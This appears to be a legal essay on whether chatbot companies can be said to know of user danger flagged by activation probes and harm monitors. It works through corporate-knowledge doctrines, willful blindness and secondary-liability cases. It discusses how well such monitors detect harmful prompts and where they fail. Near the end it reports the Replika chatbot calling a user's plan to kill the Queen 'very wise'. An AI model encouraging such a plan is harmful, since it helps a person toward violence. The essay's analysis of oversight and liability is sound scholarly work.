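These percentages are the chances that a user is planning self-harm, not that the user will die. In the example, one of the 100 users dies. If flagged and missed users face the same risk, a user flagged by the probe has about a 0.08% chance of dying, and a user whose flag survives the second stage has about a 0.9% chance. Both figures are far from practical certainty, though the risk may be serious enough to require a response.

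### Whether the model knows

Saying that the model "knew," as the family's lawyers may want to, suggests more than the experiments support, but most of their case doesn't depend on that claim. The experiments do indicate that the model uses the information about harmfulness in its activations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) breaks harmfulness into 55 narrower concepts and finds one dominant direction in the activations. Steering the model along this direction, or removing it, reduced harmful output. The steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues also indicate that the model uses this information.

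A belief needs more than a representation that the model uses. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have internal representations, but argues that a belief is a special kind that is correct if true and defective if false. When a model reads the harmless question about killing a Python process, its activations might represent "this request is dangerous", which would be a mistake, or "this text contains a violent word", which would not. A probe's score alone can't show which of these the activations represent.

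*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Harm signals meet the use criterion fairly well. Their accuracy depends on the test, and the evidence for uniformity is mixed. Llorente-Saguer found that two ways of extracting activations from the same layer gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart, and both worked well. A probe therefore finds one of several usable directions rather than a single place where the model stores a judgment about harm.

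A signal that looks like a judgment of harm may also be the model's plan to refuse. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 detectors on 15 models, using prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. At the end of the request, the signal was largely independent of whether that particular model would refuse. But in every model, the detector that Zhao and colleagues had built from this signal ranked prompts less accurately than a word-counting classifier. It also did worse than Llama Guard 3, which it had roughly matched or beaten in the original study.

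Just before the reply, the same kind of detector caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32% at the same false alarm rate. This signal closely followed each model's decision to refuse. Part of the difference came from replies that an automatic count treated as answers because they lacked stock refusal phrases. An audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. The family's most damaging claim would be that the model recognized the danger and helped anyway. Mishra and colleagues found some cases like that, but their results suggest that counting "answered" requests greatly overstates how common they are.

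Belief can also be defined by behavior. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a test similar to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on the HarmBench requests that the probes had mostly missed. By this standard, the models believed those requests were harmful. The company could have found this out by asking the model, without reading any activations, though it would have had to pay for another run.

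## Whether what a model represents is what the company knows

Even if a court accepted that the model represented the user as being in danger, the user's family would still have to show that the company knew about the danger, at least for claims such as fraud that require actual knowledge. A company has no mind of its own, so courts normally ask what the people who work for it knew.

### How a company comes to know something

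Courts ordinarily treat what an employee learns on the job as something the company knows, a rule called imputation. Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the rule in criminal law to *New York Central*, a 1909 Supreme Court decision that held corporations responsible for the knowledge and purposes of agents acting within their authority. One employee's knowledge is enough if the employee was acting at least partly for the company's benefit. So an embezzler who hides the theft from his bosses doesn't make his employer guilty of fraud, even if the company's accounts mislead investors as a result.

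Canada and the United Kingdom use a narrower rule, as Petrin explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026). There, a company is directly liable only for wrongs by officials or bodies that count as its directing minds, though it may also have to pay for the wrongs of junior employees.

If a reviewer at the chatbot company opened the flag on the user's conversation, the company knew about the flag, even if the reviewer told nobody. But the company did not necessarily know that the user was in danger, since only about 8% of the probe's flags in the example are correct. If the flag went only to a log file, no employee had knowledge that could be imputed to the company. This may be common, because the two-stage systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind can check a conversation without anyone reading it.

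### The Bank of New England case

Sometimes several employees each know part of what matters, and nobody knows all of it. The leading case on this problem is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which Judge Bownes wrote for the First Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer named James McDonough made 31 withdrawals above that amount at one bank branch. Each time, he handed a single teller two to four checks, all for less than $10,000, and received a lump sum in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

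Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers. To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it had willfully failed to file the reports, which meant that it knew of the requirement and intended to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew of the requirement if any one employee had learned of it at work. The judge also told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, a rule called the collective knowledge doctrine, so the bank knew of the requirement if employee A knew one part of it, B another and C a third.

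The judge also told the jury that it could find the bank willful if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". Jurors could consider how hard the bank had tried to teach its staff the rules and check that they followed them when deciding whether it had been indifferent. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and both tellers.

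On appeal, the bank argued that the instructions had let the jury convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed and upheld the convictions. Judge Bownes reasoned that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge among their employees.

The prosecution may not have needed the doctrine. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff had also received instructions, in a memo, in the branch manual and from a bank auditor, to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000. But the decision does not rest entirely on one teller, because the court also thought the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable.

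According to the opinion, a single teller handled each of McDonough's visits and saw the whole transaction. Elliott instead describes McDonough as using a different teller for each check, so that nobody saw the total. The instruction combined pieces of knowledge about a legal requirement, not partial observations of a customer. Using it to combine what several employees each noticed about a user in distress would extend it, though the court's reasoning about divided knowledge seems broad enough to allow that.

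### Later limits on adding knowledge together

The D.C. Circuit refused to apply the doctrine to civil fraud against the government in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for businesses involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which covers false claims made with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth.

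The trial judge told jurors to treat the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information". The jury found SAIC liable, and the court entered judgment for about $6.5 million. The D.C. Circuit threw out the fraud verdict and ordered a new trial. The instruction allowed the jury to find fraud even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. Tatel called this "a type of loose constructive knowledge" that Congress had not authorized.

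Under the SAIC decision, if a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff can still use that structure to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The decision would do little to protect a chatbot company that forbade its probe engineers to talk to its safety team.

Courts have been similarly cautious in securities fraud, where investors must prove scienter, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. In *Southland* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked to the state of mind of the officials who made or approved a statement or supplied information for it, rather than to everything the company's employees knew. The Seventh Circuit followed that rule in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008), where Judge Posner imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates earnings and a chief executive who repeats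 the figure in good faith. In that case, the company has made a false statement without scienter, even if the executive was careless.

Investors suing a company do not always have to name the guilty person. Posner also imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Somebody who approved that announcement must have known it was false. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company would struggle to blame a misunderstanding if it advertised round-the-clock monitoring for a year while its only monitor was off.

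Two law firms differently described the Second Circuit's decision in *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008), written by Judge Walker. Hunton's *Case Highlight* reported that the court had rejected collective scienter. McGuireWoods' *Second Circuit Affirms Securities Fraud Plaintiff's Ability to Plead Corporate Scienter* (2008) emphasized that plaintiffs could sue a company without showing that a particular named person had scienter, and the trial court, the Southern District of New York, later described the ruling in much the same way. The two accounts are compatible because the plaintiff doesn't have to identify who had scienter, but the facts must strongly suggest that someone did.

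Arnold & Porter's *Whose Mind Is It Anyway* (2010) found that no federal appeals court had upheld corporate liability for securities fraud on a broad theory of collective scienter. Petrin is more optimistic about the theory, but the two American decisions he cites in support come from a federal trial court in Florida and a state appeals court in California.

### How prosecutors now use the doctrine

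Federal prosecutors have also become more reluctant to rely on knowledge scattered among employees. In December 2025, two senior Justice Department officials told a conference that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they could also charge an individual, though one acknowledged that there might be exceptions (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, 2026).

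The three lawyers, all at Covington & Burling, separate collective knowledge from collective intent. Suppose one employee of the chatbot company announces that it responds to every user in crisis, while another, who hasn't seen the announcement, knows that the monitor is off. Collective knowledge would mean that the company knew both facts, while collective intent would mean that it lied, although neither employee did. Courts have sometimes accepted collective knowledge, but they have generally refused to infer intent merely by combining what different innocent employees knew.

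A prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric came close to relying on collective intent. Prosecutors told a grand jury that it could charge the company with willful safety violations based on the actions of all its employees, and in 2015 a judge let the indictment stand. But at trial, the judge told the jury it had to find that a particular employee had acted willfully. Nyquist and colleagues note that the older cases behind the 2015 ruling involved a specific regulatory duty, a loose definition of willfulness, and facts suggesting deliberate disregard of the duty. A case against a developer with no legal duty to monitor would lack at least the first of these.

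The Justice Department's policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or the family, and a later administration could reverse it. Nyquist and colleagues also warn companies not to appear to benefit from keeping information in separate departments, because prosecutors may treat the separation as intentional.

### From employees to servers

Combining what employees know doesn't help the family if no employee saw the flag. Some legal writers have therefore proposed counting the information in a company's computers as part of what the company knows.

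In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis starts from a philosophical theory that a mind can include tools outside the head. On this view, an address book or a calculator can be part of its owner's mind if it does enough to help the owner remember or think. Diamantis argues that the law must therefore sometimes treat companies as if they know the information on their servers and intend the decisions their automated systems make. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by using algorithms instead of employees to make decisions such as who gets a loan.

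This argument has some force for chatbots. If a caller told a counselor at a company's telephone helpline about a suicide plan, the law would ordinarily impute the counselor's knowledge to the company. It seems wrong that the company should lose that knowledge by replacing the counselor with software. But the counselor would have understood the caller and could have told a supervisor, and it is hard to say whether a chatbot's activations are close enough to that kind of understanding.

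Diamantis has also proposed treating an algorithm as an employee where the company substantially controls and benefits from it. Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a post for the NYU Journal of Law & Business, thinks this comparison is strained, because an AI system has no intention to benefit its employer and cannot go rogue as a person can. She would instead count the system as part of the "corporate collective", so that courts could combine its knowledge with that of employees.

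### Measuring what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to say how accessible and reliable information must be before a company counts as knowing it. He gives every procedure for finding out a fact, such as a database search or an AI system that summarizes documents, a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + cost / reference cost)

The score depends on how much time or computing a search uses relative to a reference amount, which varies with the context. If the reference is one day, an error-free search scores almost 1 if it takes a second, 0.5 if it takes a day, and about 0.03 if it takes 30 days. The error rate combines mistakes in finding information, generating an answer and checking it. If each step is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the total error rate is about 14%.

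Under this scheme, a company has actual knowledge if it ran a procedure whose score, after an allowance for limited testing, clears a high threshold. It has constructive knowledge if the best procedure available to it would have cleared a suitable threshold, whether or not anyone ran it. Perrier's example closest to the chatbot case is a medical device maker that finds, through monitoring, a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted level. The maker then has actual knowledge of a potential safety defect and must investigate, even if it does not know which patients are at risk.

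The formula gives strange scores for rare events. The probe in the chatbot example wrongly flags about 1,000 of each day's 1,000,000 conversations and misses 10 users in danger, so its error rate is about 0.1%. Running the probe costs almost nothing, so it scores about 0.999, even though only 8% of its flags are correct. A monitor that never flagged anyone would score higher, at 0.9999, because it would be wrong only about the 100 users in danger.

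Perrier partly answers this problem by asking for calibration, meaning that a system's stated confidence should match how often it is right. A calibrated monitor would assign about 8% confidence to a typical flag from the probe and about 89% to one that survived the second stage. A court could sensibly compare those figures with a threshold.

The method used to allow for limited testing also matters. Suppose the company tests the probe on 10,000 harmless conversations and it wrongly flags 10. The first statistical bound Perrier suggests shows, at 95% confidence, only that the true false positive rate is below about 1.3%. The Wilson interval, which he also mentions, gives a limit just under 0.2%. If the true rates were that high, precision would be below 1% in the first case and around 5% in the second, so expert witnesses could argue at length about which method to use.

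Perrier does not set the thresholds. He tested the scheme on two imaginary companies, with 62 invented documents and four questions. The test shows how to calculate the scores, but not whether they would match judges' decisions.

### Applying the theories to the three situations

The theories differ most when no employee has seen a flag. The table shows whether each theory would support a finding that the company knew about this user.

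| Theory | Ignored signal | Unread signal | Unbuilt monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Yes, if an employee saw convincing evidence | No, unless an employee learned what the monitor had found | No |
| Collective knowledge | Yes, if employees had enough evidence between them | No, unless employees learned enough in other ways | No, unless employees learned enough in other ways |
| Diamantis's extended mind | Yes, even if the flag reached only a log file | Yes, if the output was on a server; no, if the monitor was off | Probably not |
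| Perrier's metric | Actual knowledge, if the monitor was reliable enough | Usually constructive knowledge, if the monitor was reliable enough | Unclear |
| Brady's corporate collective | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the activations count as something the model knows |

Even on Diamantis's theory, a stored flag is only as informative as the monitor that produced it. If the company never built a monitor, the theory probably doesn't apply, because the model normally discards its activations as it works. An engineer could recompute them later, but until then the information isn't on a server.

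Perrier's answer for an unbuilt monitor depends on what "available" means. He defines constructive knowledge by the procedures that a company could have run, which suggests that they must already exist. Yet he also suggests that a regulator could argue for constructive knowledge when a bank has the data and staff to build a better system for detecting money laundering but hasn't built it. If the chatbot company's monitor took 30 days to build, the score with a one-day yardstick would be about 0.03 if that time counted, but could be close to 1 if only the running time did.

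### Objections to counting what the model holds

Current law does not treat a model as an employee or agent. Petrin explains that courts generally reserve those roles for people and legal entities, and treat a computer program as an instrument through which someone acts. He sees no sign that courts or legislatures are about to change this. Courts have held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell people. For example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. But a company can be responsible for a chatbot's statement without knowing everything the software computed to produce it.

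A second difficulty is that nobody at the company can use the information in activations until someone builds a tool to read them. In the Texas railroad case, an accident report that nobody at the ranch had seen did not prove actual knowledge, even though it could be read without any special tool. This is a good objection to treating raw activations as knowledge, but a weak one where a working monitor has already turned them into a readable flag. It is also weaker if the company could have asked the model whether the conversation was dangerous, as Wang and colleagues did with harmful requests.

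Aggregation can also punish innocent failures of communication. Elliott imagines a tax preparer who files a return without knowing that it contains false information. A colleague knows, but is out sick that day. If the firm knows whatever its employees know, it could be guilty of a crime only because the colleague was absent. Counting what the company's software stores as company knowledge makes this problem worse, since a large company's servers hold far more than its employees will ever read.

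Models learn from much of the public internet, including accident reports, medical papers and many false claims. If a company knew everything its model had learned, it would know about nearly every published danger, and would sometimes "know" two contradictory things. It would also know about every crime a user had confessed to the chatbot. Actual knowledge would no longer distinguish a company that had received a warning from one that had not.

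Perrier's conditions exclude much of what a model has absorbed, because most of it is not the output of a procedure that the company has tested, and unreliable answers get a low score. A flag from a well-tested monitor is different, because the company chose the question, measured the error rate and can retrieve the answer quickly. Limiting corporate knowledge to such signals would still cover some that the company ignored and some that it never read, without treating the company as if it knew everything its model has absorbed.

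But this limit will weaken as models improve. Asking a model a question already takes little effort, and if its answers become reliable enough, almost any fact will meet both conditions for constructive knowledge. Perrier considers only legally relevant facts, but a court still has to decide which questions the company should have asked. That decision depends on the company's duties, so the court can't make it just by measuring how easily the company could have found the answers.

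### Duties that need no state of mind

Petrin would rely more on those duties. In a June 2026 post on an Oxford law blog, *Corporate Accountability for AI*, Petrin argues for duties that fall directly on the company and that courts judge by collective, organizational standards of care. The family would have to show that the company as a whole fell short of such a standard and caused the death, but would not have to show that any employee, or the model, knew about the user.

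He prefers this to making AI a legal person, which might shield the people and companies behind it. He also prefers it to strict liability for all AI, because the risks vary too much from one use to another. He thinks most harm comes from identifiable corporate failures in areas such as design, testing, warnings and supervision. Courts have mostly looked at that conduct already, rather than at whether the AI itself did wrong.

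Elliott, writing about criminal law, offers a way to make such a standard more concrete. He would attribute collective knowledge to a company only if its internal controls could not take in the information the law required it to act on. The tax preparer would escape liability if the mistake broke the firm's policies and the firm normally followed them. Where no regulation specifies the information, courts could look at other companies' practices, how often the same kind of violation got through, and how easily the company could have fixed its controls.

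If the chatbot company ignored a signal, that would be evidence that its procedures for responding to flags had failed. If nobody read the signal, the court would ask why. If the company never built a monitor, the court would ask whether a careful developer would have built one. That last question is still hard, but a court can answer it without deciding what the model believed.

Duties of this kind can't replace knowledge where a statute requires it. Petrin accepts that a gap may remain for offenses that require specific intent or knowledge when no person or company behind the AI had either. He expects such gaps to be rare, partly because victims can often sue for negligence instead. For these offenses, a prosecutor would still normally need to show that someone at the company knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

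## When not looking counts as knowing

Courts can treat people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they knew it. This doctrine, called willful blindness, would help the family most if the company had a working monitor and chose not to look at its output. But the family would have to prove what somebody at the company actually believed, not just that the company was careless.

### The copied deep fryer

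The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outer surfaces stayed cool. In 1997, Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could legally sell the design, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers.

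SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe the patent. The Supreme Court decided that this claim requires the defendant to know that the induced acts infringe. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued Sunbeam. A lower court had treated deliberate disregard of a known risk as a form of knowledge. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose but upheld the verdict 8–1, because a jury could easily have found that Pentalpha was willfully blind.

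Under Justice Alito's opinion, the defendant must personally believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Pentalpha copied the fryer, which suggested that it thought the technology was advanced and valuable. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. Most tellingly, he hadn't told the lawyer about the copying, and Alito could think of no motive except to let the company plausibly deny knowledge later.

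Alito meant willful blindness to be harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. A manager at the chatbot company is willfully blind if they believe that a particular user is very probably planning suicide and tell staff not to open the conversation so that nobody can confirm it. A manager who thinks there is an 8% chance and does nothing may be reckless, and one who never considers the possibility may be negligent.

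The decision probably matters well beyond patents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, it was the Court's first holding that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and it could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

### Laws with a looser test

Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. They need not have deliberately avoided confirming it. A reviewer who received a flag with an 89% chance of being correct and did nothing could therefore count as knowing that the user was in danger. But the reviewer would not count as knowing this if they had honestly concluded that the user was a novelist researching a book.

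Even in federal courts, it isn't entirely clear what counts as a deliberate action. Alito cited an Eighth Circuit decision under which it is enough that a defendant had notice of likely crime and "intentionally failed to investigate", which sounds like an omission. Yet he also criticized the lower court in the fryer case for not requiring active efforts to avoid knowledge. A family's lawyers could use the Eighth Circuit's wording to argue that deciding not to look is an action, although the rest of Alito's opinion makes this difficult.

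The False Claims Act, the fraud statute in the SAIC case, is easier to satisfy. Suppose the company sells its chatbot to a public health agency and certifies with each bill that it monitors for users in danger. If the monitor is off, the certification is false. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains that deliberate ignorance under the act means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding confirmation. Reckless disregard means submitting a claim despite being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false. The government would therefore not need to show that anyone avoided checking if someone responsible for the bills was aware of the risk that the monitor was off.

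The company might argue that "monitoring" is a vague word and that a simple keyword filter qualifies. The Supreme Court greatly weakened that defense in a 2023 case about pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programs. Willamette Law Online's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu, Inc* (2023) summarizes the unanimous holding that the act's knowledge requirement depends on what the defendant subjectively knew, not on what an objectively reasonable person would have known, even if the relevant term is ambiguous. If the company's staff thought the certification was false, a more generous reading that a lawyer devised later would not protect the company.

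The evidence in that case included executives' emails. McDermott Will & Emery's *SuperValu* recounts that the executives described a discount program as a "stealthy approach" and warned employees against putting it in writing. Messages like these are useful in any case about state of mind because they can show both what people believed and that they wanted no record of it.

### Evidence about the chatbot company

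The two requirements of the fryer case call for different evidence. The table applies them to four things the company might have done.

| What the company did | Evidence of belief that this user was probably in danger | Evidence of deliberate avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off a monitor after a bad pilot | A flag on this user during the pilot | Messages showing that the company disliked what the monitor found |
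| Told staff in writing not to run a working probe | Complaints or other warnings about this user | The instruction and the reasons for it |
| Did not escalate first-stage flags | An unusually high score, or repeated flags | A rule that blocked checks the company could easily have made |
| Never built a monitor for lack of staff | Usually none, unless someone had warned the company | Usually none |

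A company has an ordinary reason to end a pilot that produces too many false alarms, but ending an accurate pilot that found more users in danger than the company wanted to deal with looks like avoidance. At the rates in the earlier example, a one-week pilot of both stages would produce about 637 flags, 567 of them correct, so an executive who read those results and switched the monitor off would know that it had worked.

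The company could also imitate Pentalpha more directly by hiring an outside auditor to assess the chatbot's safety without handing over the pilot results. A favorable report would then be a weak defense, and the company's failure to share those results might be the family's best evidence.

A written instruction not to run a probe makes the second requirement much easier to prove, but the reason for the instruction matters. An instruction to wait for the privacy team's approval is quite different from an instruction not to look because the company would have to help the users it found. The family would still need evidence for the first requirement, because a general instruction doesn't show that anyone thought this particular user was probably in danger.

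The first requirement is also the main problem when the company chose not to escalate flags from the probe. That choice was deliberate, and a second check would have raised the chance that a flag was correct from about 8% to 89%. But 8% is not a high probability, so a company that ignored an ordinary first-stage flag wasn't avoiding confirmation of something it already believed. This result seems a little perverse, because a check is most useful when the answer is uncertain. The conduct may well be reckless or negligent, but those are separate tests.

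A limit on escalation can still be damaging evidence, as it was for Backpage, a classified advertising site that the Justice Department seized in 2018. According to Just Security, prosecutors accused Backpage's managers of capping alerts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, editing prostitution ads, and coaching advertisers on getting past moderation. Two executives pleaded guilty, and prosecutors won convictions against three others. The cap was part of a pattern of active help, so a chatbot company that limited escalation only to save money would be in a much better position.

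If a flag survived the second stage and a reviewer closed it without opening the conversation, both requirements might be met, because the reviewer believed danger was highly probable and chose not to confirm it. If the flag was still waiting in a long queue when the user died, nobody had yet chosen not to check it.

A company that never built a monitor because it lacked staff will usually fail the second requirement. Pentalpha withheld a fact from the person whose job was to find the patent, whereas this company only assigned its engineers to other work. Nobody there had a score from which to form a belief about the user, either. The case would be stronger if engineers were ready to build the monitor and an executive canceled it because of what it might reveal. That would be a deliberate action, but the family would still lack evidence about the first requirement.

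Normally, the same person should also hold the belief and take the action, as Sham did. If an engineer at the chatbot company read the pilot results and an executive who hadn't seen them cut the budget, the family would need something like the disputed collective knowledge doctrine to combine the engineer's knowledge with the executive's decision.

### Knowing that it happens but not who is doing it

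The hardest obstacle is that many laws require knowledge of a particular wrong, not just that such wrongs occur. Cases on this mostly concern companies whose customers harmed somebody else. The closest chatbot example would therefore involve a user who plans an attack with the chatbot's help and injures a stranger, who sues the company for aiding the attacker. The family of a user who died by suicide would more naturally sue over the company's own conduct.

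The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered the problem in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). The jeweler Tiffany complained that people were selling counterfeits of its silver on eBay. It had bought samples in 2004 and 2005 and judged about three-quarters of them fake. The trial judge thought Tiffany's sampling method was flawed, but found that a significant portion of the silver sold as Tiffany on the site was counterfeit and that eBay knew some might be.

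Under trademark law, a company can be liable if it keeps supplying its product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. In Tiffany v. eBay, Tiffany argued that it was enough for eBay to know that counterfeits were a substantial problem on its site. The Second Circuit disagreed, requiring "some contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing". eBay wasn't liable for the listings Tiffany reported because it removed them, usually within twelve hours. Tiffany's letters and sample purchases didn't identify the sellers behind the rest.

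The court added an exception that could be very useful against a company with an unread signal. If a company has reason to suspect infringement, it "may not shield itself from learning of the particular infringing transactions". General suspicion and deliberate avoidance can therefore take the place of specific knowledge. For the chatbot company, the pilot results would be the reason for suspicion and switching off the monitor would be the avoidance, even though nobody had a belief about the individual user.

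A year later, in the fryer case, the Supreme Court set a higher standard than "reason to suspect," requiring a belief that the fact in question was highly probable. The Second Circuit nonetheless reaffirmed its willful blindness standard for trademark cases a decade later, in *Omega v. 375 Canal*, according to K&L Gates' *Manufacturers Must Not be Blind to Their Rights Against Counterfeiters*. It is uncertain whether other courts would apply the Second Circuit's standard to injuries.

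eBay itself was not willfully blind. It spent as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety, and its automated "fraud engine" searched listings using about 90 keywords specific to Tiffany. The engine missed many fakes, but eBay acted on what it learned. A chatbot company with an imperfect monitor could make the same argument. It would have less excuse for limited knowledge, however, because eBay never saw the jewelry and often could not have judged it without an expert, while a chatbot company has the entire conversation.

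The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) made general knowledge even less useful to plaintiffs who accuse a company of aiding someone else's wrongdoing. After an attack on an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS, a victim's family sued several social media companies under a statute that covers "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms and did not do enough to remove it. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Courthouse News reported that the Court also required stronger evidence of intentional help when a company's conduct was less closely connected to the attack.

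The family argued that the platforms' algorithms had actively helped by recommending ISIS content. The Court described the algorithms as "agnostic" about content and said the companies had at most "stood back and watched". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticizes this reasoning. The Court's reasoning also fits chatbots rather poorly, because a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. If it gives an attacker detailed advice, the company's product has done more than match a reader to someone else's post. That helps show assistance, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company knowingly took part.

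### The Supreme Court's decision in Cox

The U.S. Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* went further, at least for copyright. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, and claimed that these measures ended 98% of the infringement identified. But it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

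All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Plaintiffs can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seemingly rejected the older standard of knowledge plus material contribution.

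Under this rule, better information about users would not affect a provider's liability. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, pointed out that a provider could now sell an internet connection without liability to a customer who admitted that a competitor had cut him off for piracy. If courts applied the same rule to chatbots, a company would not be liable for a user's attack, even if it had a perfectly accurate flag, unless it had encouraged such attacks or built a chatbot that was useful for little else.

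The decision will probably have a narrower effect. Thomas relied on the Court's reluctance to expand copyright liability beyond its precedents, and stressed that internet providers know little about how customers use their connections and can't directly control it. A chatbot company receives every message and generates every reply. More importantly, the decision concerns liability for someone else's wrong, not whether a company was careless in designing or running its own product, which is what the family in the self-harm case would allege.

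### Whether a flag closes the gap

Harm signals could matter more under Sotomayor's opinion, which only Justice Jackson joined. She would have used the ordinary law of aiding and abetting to decide whether Cox intended to aid infringement. Under that law, a court can infer intent if a defendant went ahead despite being certain or substantially certain of the consequences. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody.

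Cox lacked this kind of knowledge because each notice identified only an internet connection. The infringer might have been anyone in a household, a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, or one of thousands of customers of a smaller provider that bought access from Cox. Sotomayor called this gap "fatal". She compared it with *Smith & Wesson* (2025), in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over sales to drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico had not shown that they knew which ones.

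A flag on a chatbot conversation narrows the gap considerably, since it usually identifies an account and the exact words that triggered it. But a probe's flag leaves doubt about whether the user intends any harm at all. The notices Cox received reported infringement that software had already detected, and the doubt was about who was responsible. An 8% chance is far from substantial certainty. Even 89% probably falls short, though it might well count as a high probability under the fryer case.

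Some flags are much stronger evidence than the average flag. If 40 of a day's 50 highest-scoring flags turned out to be correct, each would have had an 80% chance of being right. Repeated flags on the same user may also be stronger evidence than a single flag. In the example, a first flag raises the chance that a user is planning self-harm from one in 10,000 to about 8%. A second flag would raise it to about 99% if it were independent of the first. Often it won't be. For example, a nurse who regularly asks about overdoses could set off the probe every time for the same reason. A court would need to know how often repeated flags had been correct in practice, as well as how many there were.

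Sometimes the conversation itself leaves little doubt about the user's intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on Replika that he was an assassin and believed his purpose was to kill the Queen of England. The chatbot called this "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle and arrested him. Krook thinks a human who had said what the chatbot said would probably have been guilty as an accessory, though the sentencing judge did not focus on Replika's liability.

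A probe might have flagged Chail's messages, and a person reading them might have too. If an employee had seen the flag and refused to open the conversation, the argument for willful blindness would be strong. If nobody saw anything, the company's computers stored the specific information without any person knowing it, which is still a serious obstacle under all of these cases.

### Punitive damages

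This obstacle may matter less if the family seeks punitive damages. Even in a negligence suit, the family could win them by proving "conscious disregard" under California's statute. The statute refers to the safety of others, so the company need not have known which user would be hurt. A California court upheld punitive damages against Ford even though Ford didn't know which Pinto drivers would be in collisions.

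A company that has measured its traffic and found about 100 users a day planning serious self-harm is clearly aware of a risk, so the dispute would be about what it did next. Suppose an executive learned that the two-stage monitor was finding 81 of those users every day, and turned it off because responding to them would slow the product's growth. That would be strong evidence of conscious disregard, even if nobody at the company knew anything about the user who died. If the company instead replaced an unreliable monitor with prominent crisis advice for every user who mentioned suicide, the same knowledge would be much weaker evidence against it.

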